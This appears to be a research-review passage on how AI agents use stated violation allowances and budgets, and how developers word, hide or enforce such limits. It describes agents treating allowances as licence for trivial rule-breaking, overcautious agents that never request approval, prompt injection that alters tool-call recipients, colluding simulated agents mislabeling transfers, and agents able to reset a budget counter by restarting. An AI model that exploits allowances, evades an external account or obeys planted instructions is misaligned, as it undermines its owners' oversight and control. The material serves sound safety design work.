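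Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. High weights made the model less helpful, and low ones left it too harmful. None of them matched the adjustable weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Later researchers have mostly changed how the limit works. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) tracks the number of unsafe answers in each batch of 128 as well as the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable weight. As with the rewards for budgets, whether a fixed penalty encourages restraint below the limit depends on where the penalty begins. *Safe Inference-Time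 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

### A safety balance during generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind Sauté RL to a model's answers. Its system, InferenceGuard, starts each answer with a safety budget of 10 and subtracts the safety cost of the text as the model writes. It generates many 32-token continuations, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A continuation that exhausts the budget gets a very poor score, and any other is scored only on how good the answer is or is likely to become.

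They compared this with an ordinary search that adds a penalty for each unit of cost, and also ran the ordinary search with a balance instead of the penalty. The table shows results with 128 candidates for Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver-v3, which came from the third round of Safe RLHF.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
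| Alpaca | No search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Alpaca | Search with a charge | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% |
| Alpaca | Search with a balance | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% |
| Beaver-v3 | No search | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
| Beaver-v3 | Search with a charge | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% |
| Beaver-v3 | Search with a balance | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% |

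On Beaver-v3, the search with a balance kept the share of answers that went over the budget under 3%, but it did little to reduce harm within the budget, and the average cost stayed almost the same as without any search. The charge lowered the average cost much more, but about 13% of answers went over the budget. The same pattern appears on Alpaca.

Which result is better depends on whether cost below the budget reflects real harm. Ji and colleagues regard methods with a charge as "too safe on already safe answers", because the extra caution lowers reward. But if an answer with a cost of 8 is mildly harmful, the charge has an advantage that the share of answers within budget doesn't measure.

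Ji and colleagues report that the highest running cost under InferenceGuard stays just under the budget, as their theory predicts. Utilization would then be near 100% for the costliest answers. But about 12% of Alpaca's answers went over the budget, or 9% with an improved version of the system, so the result can't hold for every answer. The table doesn't give an average utilization, because its columns for average cost and budget violations evidently measure cost in different ways. The original Alpaca had an average cost of 1.33, although 70% of its answers exceeded a budget of 10.

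Here the search program reads the balance and chooses among the continuations that the language model proposes. The model never sees the balance. Ji and colleagues also considered showing the balance to methods that choose one token at a time, but found this ineffective because the balance has no influence while it is positive, and by the time it turns negative, it is too late to recover. When there is no penalty for using the balance, it helps only if the agent or the program around it looks ahead.

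*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* applies a similar check to an agent's actions. If a step's estimated risk exceeds the remaining budget, the system returns to the state before the step, rules that action out and has the agent propose another. The system is designed to maximize the run's usefulness within the budget, so it does not favor the less risky of two permitted actions.

### The missing experiment

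None of these experiments trained a language-model agent to decide how much of a stated violation allowance to use. The locked customer records from the previous section could serve as the task. Suppose each session contains twelve locked records. Skipping approval saves six steps on four of them, one step on another four, and none on the rest. The agent knows this mix but not the order of the records. Its allowance is 3, 6 or 20 violations, and its reward is the number of steps it saves.

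The number of violations should then depend on what drives the agent:

| What drives the agent | Allowance of 3 | Allowance of 6 | Allowance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving steps, with no consequence at the limit | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Saving steps, and losing all reward if it exceeds the limit | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| The same, plus a charge of 2 steps per violation | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The same limit, plus a charge of 12 steps for using the full allowance, spread evenly | 3 | 4 | 8 |
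| Reaching the stated number | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Keeping violations as low as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matches the flat spending of Lamb and colleagues' task-only agent. The fourth resembles their early charge, which falls per unit as the allowance grows. With an allowance of 3, every agent that uses its allowance within the limit behaves the same way, so an experiment with only a small allowance would reveal very little. The largest allowance separates the agents best. An agent that commits twelve violations under that allowance must be skipping approvals that would have taken no time.

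The experimenter would also vary what the agent knows. One version of the prompt would leave out the limit, another would state it once, and a third would also show the remaining balance after every step. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't plan around it, so if exceeding the limit forfeits the reward, the agent should hold back even when the allowance is 20. An agent that knows the limit can count its own violations, so showing the balance should make little difference. If violations that gain the agent almost nothing become more common when the balance is shown, the reminder itself is encouraging them.

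Testing whether agents respond to the expiry of unused violations requires training episodes that cover two sessions. Suppose the allowance is 6 per session, and the second session has eight records on which skipping approval saves six steps each. If unused violations expire, the agent should commit six in the first session, including two that save only one step each. If they carry over, it should commit four and keep two for the second session. An agent that commits six in both cases isn't responding to expiry. With an allowance of 20, the difference should disappear because the agent never runs short.

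A further comparison would show whether the agent treats an allowance as permission. One group's prompt would state only that locked records need approval, and another's would add that the session ends after a certain number of violations. If the first group never skips approval but the second skips it even with an allowance of 3, mentioning the allowance has weakened the rule. If violations also rise steadily with the stated number, the size of the allowance matters too.

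The experiments should first test an untrained agent to see which habits the model already has. Copies of the model could then be trained under the different rewards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that an agent tries, so a model that always asks for approval might never learn to use its allowance, even under a reward that favors doing so, whereas a model that already skips a few approvals could learn quickly. Each reward would need several training runs because Lamb and colleagues' results varied so much between runs.

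A simpler first test would need no new training, because some agents have already learned to adjust their steps or tokens to a stated budget. An experimenter could give one of them a violation allowance and compare it with the same model before its budget training. If the trained agent's violations follow the stated number more closely, it has learned a general way of treating allowances, and developers could be teaching this to models whenever they train them to manage tokens.

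## Choosing what to tell an agent about its limits

Developers who deploy agents have to say something about limits in the prompt, even without a direct test of how agents use a stated violation allowance. The wording can affect how many violations an agent commits for little or no gain, how often it exceeds its limit, and how much useful work it skips out of unnecessary caution. Wording that improves one of these often makes another worse.

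### From a plain prohibition to an exact balance

The simplest text states a rule without a number, such as "Changes to locked records need approval." The software may still permit ten unapproved changes before it ends the session, but the agent doesn't know about this allowance. If the agent follows the rule, unnecessary violations and overruns should both be rare.

The more likely problem is that the agent will be too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers a paragraph for agents that handle payments, which forbids Claude to send any payment itself, even after a person has approved it. In some systems, the payment tool holds each request until a person approves it. Anthropic warns that the person sees a request only if Claude calls this tool, which the paragraph forbids. A plain prohibition can therefore keep requests from reaching the person who is supposed to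 approve them.

Repeating a prohibition can also make an agent too cautious. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can lead the model to request approval for safe, expected actions. OpenAI recommends stating each rule once and naming the actions it covers. For example, a developer can let the agent read files and make local changes within its task, but require it to ask before purchases, destructive actions or changes to outside systems. Such a list reduces unnecessary approval requests without telling the agent how many violations the developer will tolerate.

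The developer could instead state the limit but not the balance, by saying, "The session ends after the eleventh unapproved change." For an agent that can still read its whole transcript, this is almost the same as showing the balance. In long sessions, where a summary replaces the early part of the transcript, the agent may lose count and either exceed the limit or stop early to be safe. It has still learned that the developer tolerates ten violations, so stating only the limit can encourage violations while doing little to help the agent stay within it.

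Telling an agent its exact remaining allowance removes counting errors, which reduces both overruns and unnecessary caution, especially when violations use unpredictable amounts of the allowance. But it can also encourage trivial violations when the agent has spare allowance that is about to expire.

Reporting the remaining allowance in coarse bands is a compromise. Suppose the program reports only "plenty left", "a few left" or "none left", and "a few" means one to three violations. An agent with three left has to decline an action that might use two, because it can't rule out having only one. This makes the agent more cautious than necessary in some cases, but it no longer has an exact number to aim for.

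A single warning near the limit is simpler still, like the letter that Quebec's insurer sends to drivers with about seven points. It should help prevent overruns, but it does little about earlier violations. If an agent knows that the warning comes after the eighth of its ten allowed violations, it can infer that it has at least three left until the warning arrives.

### Keeping the limit uncertain

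Uncertainty about exactly where a legal limit lies can make people comply too much or too little, as Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Calfee and Craswell (1985) set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

In their model, a company chooses how much of a harmful activity x to carry out, such as running trains whose sparks may set fire to fields. The company gains B(x) and other people lose L(x). A court will later decide how much was permissible, and F(x) is the probability that it sets the limit below x. If the company then has to pay for all the harm, its expected profit is

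$$P(x)=B(x)-F(x)\,L(x)$$

Let x* be the level that is best for society, where a little more activity would gain the company exactly what it costs everyone else. At that level, the company's profit changes with x at the rate

$$P'(x^*)=\bigl[1-F(x^*)\bigr]L'(x^*)-F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

The first term reflects the chance that the company goes over x* and pays nothing, which encourages more harm. The second reflects how each extra bit of activity raises the chance that the company must pay for everything, which encourages restraint. Either term can be larger. If the company pays only for harm above the limit, the second term disappears and the company always does too much.

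The courier example shows both effects. The courier's possible crossings save 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1 minutes. Suppose the company hides the limit, and the courier believes the limit is equally likely to be any number from one to five. The courier learns only at the end of the day whether it went over, and any penalty is subtracted from the minutes it saved.

| Penalty for going over | Crossings with a known limit of 3 | Crossings with a hidden limit |
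|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 3 | 5 |
| 3 minutes for each crossing over the limit | 3 | 4 |

With a penalty of 30 minutes, each crossing after the first raises the chance of going over the limit by 20 percentage points, which adds 6 minutes to the expected penalty. The courier therefore makes the crossing that saves 7 minutes and skips the one that saves 4. Because the courier doesn't know the limit, it works much like a penalty on each crossing, and the courier gives up the least valuable crossings first. The best argument for hiding a limit is that it discourages unnecessary violations long before the agent reaches the real limit.

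The argument holds only if the penalty is large. With a 4-minute penalty, each extra crossing adds only 0.8 minutes of expected penalty, so the courier makes all five and expects to go over on 80% of days. An LLM agent that has nearly finished its task may face a similarly small penalty, because it loses little if the session ends.

Hidden limits also make agents overcautious. At 50 minutes, the courier gives up crossings that save 7 and 4 minutes, though the company would have accepted both under a limit of three. The double pendulum agent was also overcautious when it couldn't see its remaining allowance, and did much worse at its task.

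Repeated training can also reveal a limit that no one states. If the limit is always three, the courier incurs the penalty on days with four crossings but never on days with three, so it will learn to stop at three. The company could draw a new limit at random every day, but the courier would still learn the range. On days with a low limit, the company would also have to penalize a second crossing that it would normally accept. Public documentation can reveal a limit too, as it does for Claude Code's thresholds of three and twenty blocked actions.

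A developer can keep a limit uncertain without lying to the agent, by saying that the session will end after an undisclosed number of violations. But it would be lying to say the session will end after the first violation when the software allows ten. An agent that then breaks the rule by accident and sees the session continue has good reason to doubt the other rules in the prompt. Keeping the limit secret may also discourage an agent from reporting its mistakes, since it can't tell whether the next one it reports will end the session. This effect is speculative, but a developer who depends on an agent's reports should take it seriously.

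### Giving the agent a reason to leave violations unused

Charging the agent for every violation, starting with the first, discourages trivial violations however much of the allowance remains. During training, the charge can be a deduction from the agent's reward, as in one of the schemes Lamb and colleagues tested for resource budgets. A charge that appears only in a prompt is weaker. The instruction "Each violation costs one point" matters only if the agent has a reason to want points, and it could make a violation seem acceptable in exchange for the point, as the fine may have done for parents in Haifa. Preventing overruns still requires a cap, and a charge that is too high makes the agent avoid violations that its owner would have accepted.

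Letting an agent carry unused violations over to later sessions can remove the rush to use them before they expire, if the agent's goals extend beyond the current session. Carry-over has had mixed results in government. A developer who allows it should cap how many violations the agent can save up.

A developer can also explain why the limit exists and say that leaving violations unused is good. Anthropic recommends giving reasons for rules. In its example, a ban on ellipses works better if Claude knows that the answer will go to a text-to-speech program that can't pronounce them. Claude can then apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention. For a violation allowance, the text might be: "An unapproved change can put a wrong amount on a customer's bill. Skip approval only when waiting would seriously delay the job. Unused exceptions are a good result."

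This text addresses the risk that an agent will treat the limit as a target. It also states what the exceptions are for, so the agent is less likely to waste effort by never using one. If it stated only that every violation was a failure, it would have nearly the same effect as a prohibition. Anthropic reports no figures for how much giving reasons helps. The behavior of Zhu and colleagues' buyers suggests that a large budget can weaken an instruction to spend little.

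### An account outside the agent

Software outside the agent can track violations and block any action that would exceed the limit, regardless of how many the agent believes it has left. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They recommend budgets and checks that work independently of the agent, and find that the evidence that agents operate safely becomes less complete as agents gain the power to change systems.

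Anthropic offers this kind of account for money. In a demonstration in *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) capped a research agent's session at 10 cents without mentioning the cap in its prompt, so the agent had no figure to spend towards. The platform paused the session at 12 cents, because it lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed its work and finished at a total cost of $1.83.

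Slightly exceeding a violation limit can do more harm than overspending a budget by two cents, because a single extra action could delete a database. The software should therefore deduct a violation from the allowance before the action takes place. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared this approach with a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit. In their simulation of purchasing agents, losses under the circuit breaker ended at 1.03 times the limit when it received loss data immediately, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived fifty time steps late.

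Programming errors can also let agents exceed their allowance. Two sub-agents may check the same balance at the same moment, each find enough left for one action, and both go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overran their budgets, and reproduced this error in an experiment. A shared counter without a lock allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a locked counter allowed it in none. Software from Docker makes an agent and its sub-agents share one budget but keeps the count only in memory, so an agent that could restart the program could restore its full allowance.

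An account can enforce a limit only on violations that it detects and measures correctly. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charged purchases at half their proper rate, total losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When they charged four times the proper rate, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. The agents also shouldn't set the charges, because when colluding agents in the simulation labeled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

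Even a perfect account doesn't prevent unnecessary violations below the limit, and it can block important work once the allowance is gone. In the simulation, a burst of purchases used up the budget, and later purchases had to wait until it renewed. Letting an outside authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93% of the later activity but added $75,000 of exposure. The system recorded these approvals in a separate account, so asking for an exception didn't increase the ordinary allowance.

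### Pooled and separate allowances

A single allowance that covers many kinds of violation can leave the most dangerous kind unprotected. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tool calls in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. A tool call consists of separate fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker can try to change one of these fields by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Changing the body may do little harm, but changing the recipient can send private information to the attacker.

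Rahman and colleagues used conformal risk control, a method that sets a filter's cutoff from labeled examples so that the expected rate of violations stays below a chosen limit. A violation here is a field that an attack has changed and the filter has let through. On the InjecAgent benchmark, they set a limit of 10% across all fields, and the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had violations in only 2.9% of them. Yet the filter let through every attacked target field (a field, such as a recipient or account, that determines where an action goes). Attacked target fields were evidently so rare that letting them all through barely raised the overall rate.

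The arithmetic is simple. Let p_r be the share of fields with role r, V_r the violation rate within that role, and α the overall limit. Then

$$\sum_r p_r V_r\le\alpha\quad\text{implies only}\quad V_r\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

On AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on agents, target fields made up about 12% of all fields. An overall limit of 1% could therefore permit violations in about 8% of target fields, and a limit of 10% could permit them in 83%. Giving target fields more weight in a single average didn't reliably fix this. Depending on the model and weighting, target violations were still as high as 21.2% under a 1% limit, or task success fell as low as 0.4%.

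Their solution, role-stratified risk control, gives each role its own limit and cutoff. In tests with six models, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 6.0% under the overall limit to zero. But the filter also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, up from 16.4%, and task success fell from 35.0% to 25.2% when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. These estimates come from recorded runs, so the agents could not respond to a blocked field by trying something else.

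Setting a separate limit for each role also requires enough examples of that role. The method adds one imaginary violation to the count as a safety margin, so the lowest limit it can support with n examples is 1/(n + 1), even if none of them are violations. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 examples. Passwords and other credentials were so rare that no model had more than 22 examples for setting the cutoff. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee covers the group's average rather than credentials alone.

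*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) sets a separate limit on the error rate for each question. A program generates several answers to a question and checks each one. It returns a further answer only if it can show that the error rate for that question is below the limit. Otherwise, it returns no answer. Accurate answers to easy questions therefore can't make up for unreliable answers to a hard one.

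This can take many answers. After n answers with an observed error rate of R̂, Mohandas bounds the true rate R, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

With δ at 0.05, it takes about 70 answers without an error to show that the rate is below 20%, and about 1,200 to show that it is below 5%. Few applications could collect that many for each question.

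Separate limits cause the opposite problem when many agents contribute to the same harm. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents, a warning about rising prices gave every agent a good reason to buy at once. When the software checked only each agent's own limits, it approved every purchase, and total exposure exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs. A shared account kept total exposure at about half the owner's limit.

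| Agents in the fleet | Exposure with individual limits only, as a multiple of the owner's limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

These results come from a simulation, but real agents do react alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed recorded runs from AgentDojo and found that a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

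Dividing the owner's limit of $250,000 equally wouldn't work well either. Each of the fifty agents would get $5,000, but a typical purchase of $15,000 uses $7,800 of the allowance, so no agent could make one, even on a day when only one needed to buy. A shared account allows the purchase, but one group of agents can then use up everyone's allowance. When one group misbehaved in the simulation, limiting it to 60% of the shared budget raised another group's completed work from 48% to 89%.

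The two results are compatible. Pooling makes sense across agents that can cause the same harm to the same owner, but not across harms of very different severity. An agent told "you have ten exceptions left" could use all ten on payment accounts. Allowing ten exceptions for formatting rules and none for payment accounts would be safer.

Showing every agent a shared balance could also start a race to spend it, because other agents can use whatever an agent leaves. Capping each agent's use within the shared limit would reduce this incentive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested such a cap as a defense against hoarding, but they did not test what happens when agents can see the shared balance.

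### What developers advise about stated budgets

Current advice for developers deals mainly with tokens and approvals, and only part of it applies to violations. Anthropic's *Task budgets* guide recommends combining its countdown with a separate hard limit on the output of each request. The same approach suits a violation allowance, where the developer can tell the agent its limit to help it plan and use software to enforce that limit. But the guide notes that the model's thinking counts against its token budget, so it thinks less as the budget runs down. An agent close to its violation limit should think more carefully, so a developer should avoid letting the token budget and the violation allowance run out at the same time.

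Other advice is to avoid showing the model an explicit count of its remaining tokens, according to jc-aiwiki's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's guide to that model. If developers have to show a count, they should add that the model has plenty of room and shouldn't stop because of the count. Anthropic's general prompting guide includes similar text for systems that automatically free up context space, telling the model not to stop early over concerns about running out of tokens.

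These token-budget templates treat unused tokens as a sign that the agent may have given up too soon. Telling an agent "You have plenty of exceptions left, so don't let the limit hold you back" would encourage the violations the developer wants to avoid. A developer who adapts such a template for violations needs to reverse this part of it.

Anthropic also says that its payment instructions guide Claude but don't enforce anything. If an agent must never send a payment, Anthropic advises giving it a tool that can request payments and no tool that can send them.

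### One task under three texts

Take the earlier job with twelve locked customer records, where skipping approval saves six steps on four of them, one step on another four, and none on the rest. The owner thinks a saving of six steps justifies an unapproved change and a saving of one step doesn't. The software ends the session at the eleventh unapproved change, whatever the prompt says. The owner considers three texts:

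- **Rule only:** "Changes to locked records need approval."
- **Balance:** The same rule, followed by "The session ends after the eleventh unapproved change. You have ten left," with an update after each one.
- **Balance and reason:** The balance text, followed by "Unapproved changes can cause billing errors. Skip approval only when it saves at least five steps. Unused exceptions are a good result."

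The predictions below are inferred by assuming that the agent obeys a plain rule, treats a stated allowance as permission to save steps, and follows an explicit preference. The last column gives the closest measured result for each, but none of these results involves a language model's violations.

| Text | Unapproved changes (inferred) | Extra steps for approvals (inferred) | Closest result (measured) |
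|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 0 | 28 | A simulated robot stayed far below a limit when it couldn't see its balance |
| Balance | 8 | 0 | A customer-service agent's average tool calls rose from 6.59 to 6.82 out of 50 |
| Balance and reason | 4 | 4 | Buyers with orders to minimize the price won smaller discounts when their budgets were larger |

The rule-only text prevents violations but wastes 24 steps on approvals the owner would gladly have skipped. The balance text saves those steps but leads to four violations that save only one step each. If the text also gives the reason, the agent should make exactly the four unapproved changes the owner wants.

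The measured results suggest these predictions could be wrong in two ways. The customer-service agent barely reacted to its balance, even with advice on how to use it, so the balance text might produce far fewer than eight violations. The buyers' behavior suggests that a generous limit can weaken an instruction to minimize, so the last text might produce more than four. But that text's five-step threshold is more specific than the buyers' instruction, which may make it easier to follow.

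The rule-only text suits an owner who considers any unapproved change serious and can accept the extra steps. If some exceptions are worthwhile, the text with a reason is better, because the agent can see from it which ones are. The balance text alone is hard to recommend, since the agent sees a number and has to guess what it is for.
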